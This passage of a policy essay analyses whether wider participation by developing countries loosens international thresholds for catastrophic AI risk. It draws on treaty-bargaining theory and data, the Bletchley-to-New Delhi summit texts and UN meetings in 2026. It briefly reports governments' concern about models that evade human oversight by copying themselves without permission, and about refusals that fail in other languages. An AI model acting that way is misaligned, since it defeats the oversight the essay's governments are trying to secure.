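A training pause would hurt frontier companies and, as Bostrom points out, also delay any cures that better models would have brought. How much a country loses depends on how far behind the frontier it is. A clinic in Rwanda that is only starting to use AI will gain mainly from models that already exist, and a pause would leave those in place. The pause might make these models cheaper, if companies rented out chips they would otherwise have used for training, or keep them expensive, if no newer models came along to push prices down. Countries that adopt AI late would eventually reach a permanent cap too, so poor countries should accept a short pause more readily than a permanent cap.

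Limits on open-weight models are harder to classify. A ban on releasing them is formally a rule for developers, but much of the burden falls on users, so politically it is a limit on spreading AI. *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) proposed that signatories of the declaration at India's AI summit commit to open-weight models as part of a public stock of AI resources for poorer countries, with safeguards so that openness would not spread the risks. By July 2026, Indian companies were considering the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and Qwen, partly because they could run them cheaply on domestic equipment.

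According to enamara, Africa faces a double bind because it needs small models that run on ordinary computers to take part in the AI economy, but such models would also make it easier to attack the infrastructure Africans are trying to build.

How much a ban would hurt poor countries depends on how much the dangerous abilities overlap with the useful ones. The overlap is large in cybersecurity, because a bank and a thief both want to find flaws in the bank's software. It is smaller in biology. A rural clinic needs help with diagnosis and has no use for a more infectious virus, although some vaccine researchers may need abilities close to the dangerous ones. A government acting in its country's interests would therefore resist a ban on open models with strong cyber skills more than a ban on open models that help people make biological weapons.

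Biological design tools, AI models that help scientists design proteins or other biological molecules, can be small and cheap to train, so a limit on large training runs would miss them. California's computing threshold would also exclude them. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, warns that the computing power used to train a model does not necessarily reflect its biological risk, and that most existing AI strategies exclude small, narrow models.

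If a university laboratory can build such a tool, a limit on building AI would also bind scientists in Brazil or India, and their governments would have less reason to support it. As a compromise, NTI suggests that developing countries should press for strict rules where most models are built, provided that the rules do not hold back health care. It also recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, which checks customers who want to turn a design into physical material, whichever model produced the design. Most governments have hardly begun to consider the problem. NTI assessed 141 countries in the Global South and found that 27 per cent had a national AI strategy and that none of those strategies addressed biosecurity.

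### What developing countries should be expected to support

If governments follow these interests, developing countries would probably support pauses and mandatory testing that bind only frontier companies. They would probably resist bans on open-weight models and closed lists of vetted users, though less strongly if they are on the list. A proposal that combines both kinds of limit would probably divide these countries. For example, a treaty that paused the largest training runs and also banned the release of open weights might lose states that would have signed for the pause alone.

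The prediction would fail if developing countries opposed limits on training even when their own access was secure, or if they accepted closed lists without asking for anything in return. India's response to Mythos supports only the prediction's claim about resistance. Indian officials asked for access to the model, and their reported requests included no limit on building the next one. If other governments also care much more about access than about what frontier companies build, their participation could loosen catastrophic thresholds even though their countries would gain from tighter ones.

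## What theory and treaty data say about large negotiations

Governments that want a strict threshold may still end up with a lax one, because the outcome of a negotiation depends on its decision rule as well as on what the participants want. In international talks, the usual rule is that everyone must agree.

### The law of the least ambitious programme

In a 1980 book on North-East Atlantic fisheries, the political scientist Arild Underdal argued that if an agreement needs the consent of every significant party, and each party judges the agreement only on its own merits, joint action will be "limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". This is the law of the least ambitious programme. *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) lists three assumptions behind it: a decision needs the consent of all the states it applies to, governments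 weigh the consequences they expect, and each cares only about its own gains and losses.

Suppose seven states are negotiating a limit on a scale from 0, a complete ban, to 10, no limit. Their preferred limits are 2, 3, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 9. If the talks fail there will be no limit, so each state accepts any proposal that is at least as close to its preference as 10 is. A state that prefers p is 10 − p away from no limit, so the strictest proposal it accepts is p − (10 − p), or 2p − 10. If this is negative, the state would accept even a ban.

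| Preferred limit | Distance from no limit | Strictest limit the state accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 (two states) | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 9 | 1 | 8 |

Under consensus, the strictest possible limit is 8, although five of the seven states want 6 or lower. Under majority rule, the result is 4, the median preference, because four states prefer it to anything laxer and four prefer it to anything stricter. If the two laxest states stay away, the other five can agree on any limit down to 2. But that agreement does not bind the two states that most want to go further, so it restrains almost nobody if they are the ones building frontier AI.

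### What a newcomer changes

Under consensus, a new state loosens the strictest possible agreement only if it is laxer than every state already present. If an eighth state joins the talks and prefers 9.5, the strictest limit it accepts is 9, so the strictest possible agreement loosens from 8 to 9. If it prefers 8.5, it would accept 7, but the strictest possible agreement stays at 8 because the state that prefers 9 still refuses anything lower.

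Strict newcomers can't move that boundary, however many join, but they can pull the outcome towards it. The seven states could settle anywhere between 8 and 9. Suppose that one of them, chosen at random, makes a single offer that the others must accept or reject. The state that prefers 9 would offer 9, and each of the other six would offer 8, so the average outcome is 8.14. Doubling the membership by adding seven more strict states lowers the average only to 8.07. In real talks, strict newcomers may achieve more by embarrassing the laxest state, but the law gives no reason to expect that.

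The United States has rejected global governance of AI, which in this example means it prefers a limit of 10. A state with that preference accepts only 10, so consensus talks that include it produce no limit. Malawi could not change this outcome by joining, whether it wanted a limit of 2 or none. Broader participation would start to matter if the frontier states came to want some limit, and it would then do harm only if a newcomer wanted a laxer limit than they did.

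A newcomer laxer than every state already present may be hard to find for limits on building AI, because frontier states are already the laxest parties if the exposure argument is right. For limits on spreading AI, importing countries may well be laxer than frontier states because they want access. Suppose the laxest state present prefers a limit of 6, which makes an agreement as strict as 2 possible. If an importing country that prefers 8 joins, the strictest possible agreement becomes 6. Adding the same countries under the same rule could therefore leave limits on building AI unchanged while loosening limits on spreading it.

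Underdal added the qualification in 1998 that only pivotal parties, meaning those whose participation is indispensable, have a real veto. Malawi is not pivotal to a limit on training runs, because other states could adopt one without it and lose almost nothing. A country that hosts large data centres might be pivotal to a limit on access to computing power. A formal consensus rule gives both countries the same power to block a text, so negotiators have good reason to consider the decision rule before inviting countries to take part.

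A November 2026 conference in Geneva showed how little a majority can do against a few opponents under a consensus rule. The conference brought together parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms, has 128 parties and works by consensus. More than 100 states wanted new law on autonomous weapons, and a group led by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a binding treaty negotiated within a year, according to the *Guardian* report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported from Geneva that Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate". The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left its legal status open.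 JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to opposition from both the United States and Russia.

The hundred states did keep the subject on the agenda, and they could still write a treaty in another forum to restrain their own armies.

### When consensus protects a strict limit

The law assumes that if talks fail, every state does as it likes. Hovi and Sprinz point out that an existing agreement often stays in force instead, and a state can then use its veto to keep strict terms from being loosened.

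Suppose the seven states already have a limit of 5, which stays unless all of them agree to change it. The states that prefer 6, 8 and 9 would like to loosen it, but the state that prefers 2 can refuse. The stricter states can't tighten it either. Even a newcomer that wanted no limit could not weaken the agreement, and a strict newcomer would add another veto against doing so. Whether broad participation is dangerous therefore depends partly on when states join, since lax states do the most damage while the first limit is being written.

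The convention on trade in endangered species works similarly but doesn't require consensus. Its parties need a two-thirds majority to ban trade in a species and the same majority to lift the ban, so just over a third of them can keep a ban in place.

This protection has two weaknesses for AI. First, a frontier state that dislikes a treaty can leave it, and a state usually loses less by leaving a single treaty than by leaving something like the European Union. Second, a fixed limit goes out of date, and a hundred governments with vetoes could not revise a treaty as often as Anthropic revises its own policy. If developers learn to get more from the same amount of computing power, a fixed computing threshold would allow increasingly capable models, and one lax state could veto lowering it.

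The order of voting can also affect which limit is adopted. Suppose one state prefers a limit of 4 and another prefers 6, but both would rather have either limit than none. If they vote on 6 first, the stricter state can safely reject it, knowing the other will then accept 4 over no limit. If they vote on 4 first, the laxer state can likewise reject it and get 6. Whoever sets the agenda therefore has some power over the result, even under consensus.

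### Breadth against depth

Many scholars have concluded that an international agreement can be broad (have many members) or deep (demand a lot of them), but not both. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) therefore recommended starting with a few committed states and admitting others in sequence, as they become willing to accept strict rules.

For example, if eleven states all join an organisation at the start and vote on one pollution limit for everybody, the sixth-strictest state is in the middle and its preference wins. If only the five strictest states start the organisation, the third-strictest state's preference wins, so the limit is tighter.

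Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, replied that the trade-off comes from assuming the same limit for every country. If two countries with strict limits on polluting a shared lake admit a less willing third country to their treaty, they can keep their own limits and give the newcomer a laxer one that is still below its current pollution. Real treaties often work this way. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for instance, set different emission limits for different countries.

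Gilligan gives an example with five states. Without a treaty, four of them would each emit one unit of pollution and the fifth would emit two, for a total of six. One of the four proposes a treaty.

| | Proposer | Each of the next three | Fifth state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Treaty without the fifth state | 0.47 | 0.33 | 2 | 3.47 |
| Treaty with all five | 0.51 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.18 |

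Including the fifth and dirtiest state makes the treaty deeper, because the three states in the middle column cut their pollution further now that the fifth gives them something in return. This result depends on a rule in Gilligan's model that if any invited state refuses, nobody gets a treaty and bargaining continues. Without that rule, the fifth state would do better to stay out and enjoy the cleaner water without cutting its own pollution.

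The argument applies only partly to AI. Pollution adds up, so every country's cut helps, but the danger from frontier AI depends much more on the most dangerous model that anyone builds. If six states accept a limit of 2 and the seventh gets a special limit of 8, the world still faces models at level 8. Gilligan's strict states also make cuts of their own in exchange for the lax state's restraint. A country that trains no frontier models has no training runs to cut, so it would have to offer something else that the frontier states want.

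The rest of a threshold agreement would work better if members had different duties. Frontier states could accept testing and inspection, and other members could agree to report incidents or screen orders for synthetic DNA.

### What the treaty record shows

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested the trade-off on 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. They counted how many countries had ratified each one by 2006, which ranged from 1 to 180, and allowed for how long it had been open. They also recorded whether each one contained certain features.

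| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% |
| Monitoring | +6%, not statistically significant |
| Enforcement | +6%, not statistically significant |
| Dispute settlement | +29% |
| Its own secretariat | −34% |
| Assistance for all members | +79% |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% |

Precise targets discouraged some countries from joining treaties, but monitoring and enforcement provisions apparently did not. This is encouraging for anyone who wants outside checks on AI developers, though Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that many of the enforcement provisions may have been too weak to deter countries.

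The figure for assistance to developing countries is very large, and it held up in an analysis of ratifications by only the poorest tenth of countries. But it doesn't isolate the effect of adding a fund to a treaty. Negotiators are most likely to offer assistance when they need many developing countries to join, and some of those countries would probably have ratified anyway.

The study also counts who joined a finished text, so it can't detect a strict target that negotiators had already dropped to keep a reluctant government in the talks. Bernauer and colleagues say that they probably underestimate how strongly specific obligations deter countries from joining, and that the toughest problems may never produce a treaty. Their results are better evidence about how to win signatures for a threshold than about how strict the threshold will be.

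Trade data offer evidence of what happens after an organisation has formed. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* (Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge, 2021) uses a standard statistical model of trade between pairs of countries to estimate how much extra trade came from joint membership in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO). The estimated effect of each institution was largest when it had the fewest members and became statistically insignificant as more countries joined.

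Bearce and colleagues blame consensus decision-making, which made it hard to agree on new rules and enforce old ones. Under the GATT, a government that lost a case could block the ruling against it. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because tariffs were very high after the Second World War and the early members could make the easy cuts first. Later rounds might have achieved less whichever countries took part.

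Founding members sometimes used the veto too. The WTO reversed the rule on disputes, so that a panel's ruling now stands unless every member agrees to reject it. But members still appoint appeal judges by consensus, and the United States, a founder, blocked appointments. By December 2019 the appeals body had only one judge left, and it needs three to hear a case. If an AI treaty had a panel to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, the reversed rule would stop a frontier state from vetoing the finding, but the treaty would also need to protect the panel's appointments and budget.

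### Ways round the least willing state

Majority voting removes each state's veto and lets newcomers influence the outcome. The median of the original seven states moves from 4 to 3 if two states that prefer 2 join, and to 6 if the two newcomers prefer 9. In the late 1980s, European talks on catalytic converters for small cars stalled under unanimity, and an ambitious rule became possible once majority voting replaced it. Bernauer and colleagues found no significant difference in ratifications between treaties that required unanimity and those that did not, so the prospect of losing a vote may worry governments less than one would think.

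However, a state that loses a vote at an international conference can usually refuse to sign. The two laxest of the seven states would rather have no limit than a limit of 4, so they would leave. Majority voting would then produce much the same result as never inviting them, which may be why it is rare. In the environmental regimes that Hovi and Sprinz describe, treaties formally require unanimity or consensus in 47 per cent of cases, but the parties use one or the other in 79 per cent.

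An opt-out lets a reluctant state remain a member without accepting a particular duty. The others can then write a strict text, while the reluctant state still attends meetings and may share information. If the state that opts out builds frontier AI, the text sets a lower threshold but loses almost all its coverage.

Victor (2006), in *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, favors starting with a small club of the countries that matter most. This seems well suited to frontier AI, since so few countries build it. If the United States and China alone agreed on a threshold, it would cover most of the world's frontier companies. But a small club may have lax members, and the people exposed to its decisions would again have no say. A club of strict non-frontier states would have no frontier companies of its own to regulate, so it would need something those companies want,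 such as a large market that it could close to models over the limit.

A large treaty with modest targets is sometimes better than a small, strict one. Finus and Maus show in *Modesty May Pay* that modest targets can attract enough extra members to make a treaty more successful overall. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* finds that a coalition can start small and grow. In its model, loose, broad agreements leave everyone better off than tight, narrow ones, although the broad agreements don't last as long. Both models concern environmental agreements. Extra members that don't build AI would be worth less in a treaty against a danger that a single developer could cause.

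Side payments change what the least willing state will accept. If the others give the state that prefers 9 something worth two units, it will accept a limit of 6 instead of 8. The state that prefers 8 already accepts 6, so 6 becomes the strictest possible agreement. To reach 5, the others would have to give three units to the state that prefers 9 and one unit to the state that prefers 8. Side payments can also isolate a state. When European governments negotiated limits on pollution from large power plants in the 1980s, some of them compensated Britain's allies, and Britain, left alone, accepted the limits despite having a veto.

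In environmental treaties, money usually goes from rich countries to poor ones. That arrangement would suit an agreement in which developing countries accept limits on the spread of AI in return for benefits. It works badly for limits on building AI if the United States is the least willing party, because the countries that most want the limit may be the least able to pay for it.

### How added topics weaken a text

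Broad participation can weaken a threshold even if every government involved supports it. More governments bring more concerns, such as jobs, surveillance, language and access to computing power. These concerns are legitimate, but negotiators have limited time, and only so many subjects can be prominent in a text.

Agreement becomes even harder when negotiators bundle topics together. Under the WTO's "single undertaking", nothing is agreed until everything is agreed. If each topic independently has a 90 per cent chance of being settled, an agreement on ten topics has a 35 per cent chance of success, and an agreement on 20 has a 12 per cent chance. An AI threshold that nobody disputes could therefore fail because of disagreement on other topics. The WTO's Doha round, which began in 2001, ended after 14 years without completing its agenda. Goldstein and Sykes argue that bundling and consensus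 also weakened American political support for the organisation.

A long list of harms can also soften the consequences of crossing a threshold. Halting training is a sensible response to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but a strange one if the model puts translators out of work. Negotiators who want one procedure for both will be tempted to choose a response mild enough for either, so crossing the weapons threshold would trigger a weaker response than it would under a narrower agreement.

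Extra topics can also help, because a government that cares little about catastrophic risk may sign to gain something from another chapter, which amounts to a side payment. Separate agreements avoid the bundling problem but lose some of these trades.

The ozone negotiators found a workable compromise. The Vienna Convention set no specific targets for cutting ozone-depleting chemicals. The Montreal Protocol and its amendments later added targets and a fund for developing countries. An AI agreement could likewise put catastrophic thresholds in a separate protocol, with only the benefits governments need in order to accept them.

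## AI summit texts from Bletchley to New Delhi

Each of the four AI summits since 2023 has ended with a joint text for governments to endorse. The texts are not binding, but they show what governments were willing to support publicly. From the first summit to the fourth, the number of endorsing countries rose from 28 to 89, and the wording went from a warning of catastrophic harm to no mention of risk.

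### The four texts

The first summit was held in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England to discuss the dangers of frontier AI. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The attending governments agreed to work on safety tests but set no thresholds.

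Thresholds came up at the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. The summit produced two main texts, both reprinted in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten rich countries and the EU signed a general declaration. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a more specific statement, which described two sources of severe risk: models that give real help with chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight, for example by copying themselves without permission. The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which the risk would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit.

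The Paris statement of February 2025 contains no such proposals (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Its signatories praised the two earlier summits and then wrote mostly about digital divides, energy and jobs. The only specific risk they promised to keep addressing was the risk to "information integrity".

The New Delhi text of February 2026 doesn't contain the words "safety", "risk", "frontier" or "threshold". Its closest reference to these topics is the statement that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" (quoted from the Embassy of India, Belgrade's version, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026).

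| Text | Endorsed by | Who refused or was missing | Catastrophic harm | Thresholds or red lines | Access and development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Russia was missing | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" is possible | None; work on tests and metrics | Welcomes policies that help developing countries build AI capacity |
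| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | No developing country signed | Not mentioned | None; notes the companies' own safety commitments | Calls for bridging digital divides |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China attended but did not sign; Brazil was missing | "Severe risks" from weapons help and loss of oversight | Plan to identify thresholds before Paris; no red lines | Wants benefits shared equitably, and joint research with developing countries |
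| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | The US and the UK refused | Not mentioned | None | Help for developing countries to build AI capacity; a platform for public-interest AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 89 countries, the EU and a UN farming fund | Nigeria and South Africa, which signed in Paris, were missing | Not mentioned | None | Affordable access to AI resources for all countries, through voluntary schemes |

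Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection from the think tank Carnegie India, count 15 references to AI safety at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, six in Paris and none in New Delhi. They list India as missing from Seoul because they use the leaders' declaration, but India did sign the ministers' statement, which is the Seoul text that covers thresholds.

The first-day list of Paris signatories in the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has 58 entries for countries, but Estonia appears twice, so only 57 countries had signed. Cambodia's later signature brought the total to 58.

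### How many states endorsed the New Delhi text

Published signatory counts for the New Delhi text differ because governments kept signing and because some reports count only countries. On Friday, February 20, the text had more than 70 signatories, and India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, hoped to pass 80, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026). His government published the text a day late to collect more signatures. By then it had 88, from 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The organisations were the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development.

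Bangladesh brought the total to 89, which matches both the figure MLex (2026) gave on February 23 and the embassy's list of names. Costa Rica and Guatemala raised it to 91 by February 24, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Those 91 are 89 countries and two organisations. Singh and colleagues later give 92, once as the total and once as the number of countries alone, so 91 is the last figure that the known names support.

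### What India wanted

India's summit was the first in a developing country. The earlier summits had mostly dealt with how to make frontier models safe, but Indian officials wanted to discuss how farmers, patients and schools would get useful AI and who would control the computing power behind it. The Permanent Mission of India to the UN had said beforehand that success should be measured by lives improved, not declarations signed.

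The organisers arranged the summit around three themes (people, planet and progress) and seven working groups: human capital, inclusion, safe and trusted AI, resilience, science, democratising AI resources, and AI for economic growth and social good. One group covered safety, but negotiators softened its work. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a consultancy's account, reports that they renamed a proposed "AI Safety Commons" the "Trusted AI Commons", a voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. Apart from the Commons, the declaration's safety paragraph recognises "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that enable innovation.

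The wording on access is more positive, but it commits governments to just as little. The endorsers recognise "the importance of enhancing the affordability of and access to AI resources". They then "take note" of the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary document that only 25 countries and organisations endorsed. Nobody promised money, chips or models, so developing countries would have gained very little if they had traded away the language on catastrophe for access.

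Thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and India's Sarvam AI, made two voluntary commitments. They would publish anonymised data on how people use their systems, to help governments understand the effects on jobs and productivity. They would also improve how they test their models in neglected languages and cultures. In Seoul, by contrast, 16 companies had promised to write frameworks for managing severe risks, as Transformer's *Leaked* recounts.

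The companies' promise on languages could still make catastrophic thresholds work better. If a model refuses to help with a weapon in English but agrees in Swahili, a company that tests only in English will think the model is safer than it is. But the companies did not say what they would do if a model failed a test in Swahili.

### What ministers said about safety

The high-level public discussions in New Delhi largely left out biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to DGA Group. Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary* (2026) reports that ministers from dozens of countries asked at the plenary for shared benefits and warned against AI concentrating wealth and power. Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for responsible governance as well as wider access, according to *India AI summit* (Kapoor, 2026).

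Catastrophic risks came up mainly at side events. AI Safety Connect, a group that organises meetings on frontier safety, held a ministerial session on February 20. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) shows more clearly what non-frontier governments were asking for.

Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister, began with fraud, deepfakes and harm to children and old people. His main point was that standards and laws are only "strong on paper" unless a country has an agency able to apply them. He wanted South-East Asian governments to build their own agencies and then learn from one another. Malaysia is not among the known endorsers of the New Delhi text.

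Josephine Teo, the digital minister of Singapore, a rich non-frontier state, said that small states rely on technology from elsewhere and don't always get to set the rules. She compared AI safety to the distance that air traffic controllers keep behind a very large aircraft. She said ministers have to base that distance on research, tests and simulations in different weather, and airlines would struggle if every airport chose a different one. This is an argument for common thresholds based on evidence, though she didn't propose specific levels.

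Sangbu Kim, a World Bank vice president, said countries with little technical capacity cannot foresee new kinds of attack. He wanted them to work with advanced companies that attack their own systems to find weak points.

All three asked for better tests, skills or enforcement, which would tighten the part of a threshold that covers who checks it, but none asked for a lower limit on what companies may build. The calls to slow down came from others on the panel. Mathias Cormann, who heads the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, said that developers should occasionally pause to test and audit. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wanted the leading laboratories to end their race. One panel is a small sample, and Malaysia was the only developing country with a minister on it.

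### Why the United States signed

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, stated the American position in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026): "We totally reject global governance of AI." He also claimed that a focus on safety and speculative risks would hurt developing countries by isolating them from the AI economy. He offered them American technology and new sources of finance to buy it.

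The United States nevertheless endorsed the declaration, after refusing to sign in Paris. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules. This is plausible, but the signature is weak evidence for it because the text called for nothing the United States wasn't already doing. The day before India published the text, India and the United States also signed a bilateral declaration promising an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", according to Aletihad (2026).

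Critics thought the declaration conceded too much to win unanimous support. One told AFP that it did not meaningfully protect the public, in a report published by Khaleej Times as *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. Cyrus Hodes, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, told Asianet Newsable that the word safety "keeps missing from the title" of these meetings and, he feared, from the agenda. DGA Group reports that the safety community was also concerned that the United States refused to make safety a priority.

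These critics have a good case about the text. It is less clear that the developing countries that endorsed it are to blame.

### Why the language on catastrophe disappeared

Participation roughly tripled while the language on catastrophe disappeared from the summit texts. This is what one would expect if newcomers cared less about catastrophe, or if the topics they added crowded it out.

The timing fits this explanation poorly, because the largest loss came in Paris. By the World Bank's income groups, developing countries made up 10 of the 28 countries at Bletchley, 9 of the 27 behind the Seoul ministers' statement, and 18 of the 58 in Paris. Their share was slightly lower in Paris, where the text dropped thresholds, than in Seoul, where ministers had promised them. It rose only afterwards, to 39 of the 87 countries on the Indian embassy's list. Under a strict consensus rule, one newcomer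 that wanted looser terms could weaken a text, whatever its group's share. But a government that dislikes a summit text can decline to sign it, as the United States and Britain did in Paris.

India, Indonesia, Kenya and Rwanda signed at all four summits. They accepted the warning of catastrophic harm, then the plan for thresholds, and then two texts with neither. France, Germany and Japan did the same, though they also signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul. Unless all these governments changed their minds at about the same time, their signatures mostly show that they were willing to accept each text they were offered.

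#### The hosts' choices

The host largely determines that text. Transformer obtained a draft of the Paris statement dated January 30, 2025, nearly two weeks before the summit ended. The draft was almost the same as the final version and already lacked the thresholds. Anne Bouverot, the French official in charge of the summit, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called the draft "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk".

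The New Delhi wording was also settled early. A draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated February 10, is nearly identical to the text that India published on February 21. The draft already included the Trusted AI Commons and did not mention safety, so the ministers who spoke at the summit did not weaken the text there, and neither did the countries that signed late. Developing countries could have influenced earlier drafts, or Indian officials could have left out what they expected others to reject, but the published versions don't show which.

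#### The change in American policy

The Biden administration endorsed the first two summits' texts, and the Trump administration has rejected their approach. This change helps to explain the New Delhi text better than the Paris one, because French officials did not write theirs to please Washington. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK's AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that signing something like the Paris draft would not be in the new administration's interests. The draft emphasised diversity, inclusivity and sustainability, and the final text kept all three themes.

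None of those three words appears in the New Delhi declaration. The working group on inclusion became a chapter on "access for social empowerment", and "safe and trusted AI" became "secure and trusted AI". DGA Group says that some provisions appear to have been softened under external pressure, but it does not name the country responsible. The United States seems the most likely source, since Kratsios had complained in New Delhi of "ideological, risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity". India had made inclusivity a central theme, so its absence suggests that India gave way to another country.

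If so, New Delhi was a lowest-common-denominator outcome in which the least willing party was a frontier state. The dozens of developing countries that joined did not cause the problem, and they could not have solved it while India wanted an American signature.

Countries can refuse to sign a summit text for reasons other than wanting laxer rules. Britain refused to sign in Paris, and its government complained that the text did not go far enough on national security and was unclear about global governance.

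#### Company lobbying

Companies had a motive and an opportunity to weaken the texts. Singh and Verdier, who co-chaired the working group on governance that prepared for Paris, write in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that seven technology companies sat on it with 29 states. After New Delhi, Torres praised the American delegation for rejecting global governance, in a piece for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. But that praise shows only that the result suited American business. Companies were also involved in the Seoul summit, where they made promises about severe risks, so their presence alone doesn't explain why later texts were weaker.

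#### Safety work in other places

Governments may have dropped safety from the summit texts because they were pursuing it elsewhere. Experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio presented the International AI Safety Report in New Delhi, and Brookings points out that it discusses thresholds for dangerous capabilities and commitments to act when a model reaches one. An international network of government safety institutes still meets. The OECD runs a system in which developers report how they manage risks, and Cormann said 25 organisations in nine countries had sent detailed reports. DGA Group expects scientific associations to take over more of the work.

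This makes the New Delhi text look less alarming, since leaving out a word doesn't remove a safeguard that exists elsewhere. However, a scientific report and a reporting system don't replace the ministers' plan in Seoul to identify thresholds as governments. Neither later summit text contains any thresholds or sets a new date for them.

#### What Paris and Seoul reveal

Paris is a less clear case than it would be if France had run it alone, because India was co-chair. Abhishek Singh, an Indian official, led the governance working group with a French official, and StratNews Global reported that Modi argued at the summit that governance was about more than managing risks. Indian officials may therefore have helped remove the thresholds. But France, a rich country with its own AI industry, was the senior partner, and Bouverot's remarks make it hard to believe that it wanted to keep them. The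 language on catastrophe had disappeared a year before any developing country hosted a summit alone.

Four summits are too few to isolate the effect of participation, because the host, the American government, the state of AI and the list of signatories all changed over the series. Signing a text also doesn't mean that a country had a real say in its wording. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined the New Delhi declaration after India had published it, and may have had no influence on it. The texts also don't show how strict a binding threshold these governments would accept, because no summit offered them one.

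The texts show that some developing countries will sign a serious document about catastrophe, contrary to the strongest version of the claim. In Seoul, ministers from India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Türkiye and Ukraine signed the plan to identify thresholds, which the leaders of ten rich countries did not mention. Ministers often sign more detailed documents than leaders do, so the difference doesn't prove that the nine countries made the text stricter. China, a frontier state, attended the same meeting but did not sign the plan, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

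## What developing states said about AI limits at the UN in 2026

Governments choose what to say in their own speeches, whereas a summit's host largely writes the summit's text. Developing countries had three major opportunities to speak about AI at the UN in 2026: the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on July 6 and 7, a Security Council meeting on September 23, and the General Assembly's general debate in the same week. The leaders and ministers whose remarks the press reported mostly asked for technology and a role in writing the rules, and hardly any asked for a limit on what frontier companies may build.

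### How many governments took part

In the General Assembly, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Only five delegations had raised it four years earlier, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a large rise is unsurprising. In this tally, a passing sentence about better harvests counts the same as a warning about losing control of AI.

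Delegations from 163 countries attended the Geneva meeting, according to the official count in the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, though some accounts put the number nearer 170. Even 163 is nearly twice the number of countries that endorsed the New Delhi summit text. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, points out that international AI rules had mostly come from national and regional initiatives or from fairly exclusive bodies such as the G7 and the OECD. The UN Dialogue is the first forum with a General Assembly mandate in which every government can discuss AI governance.

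At the United Nations Global Dialogue, governments exchange views and good practice but do not negotiate binding limits. They were heard there, but some groups had difficulty getting a hearing. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, coalitions of civil society organisations asked the UN to help people from the Global South obtain visas, confirm speakers at least two weeks ahead, and find a way for those who could not take the floor to contribute.

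The Security Council meeting was smaller but more relevant to catastrophic thresholds. The Center on International Cooperation calls it the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. The Council has only 15 members, so most developing countries made their case in the Assembly.

### What ten governments asked for

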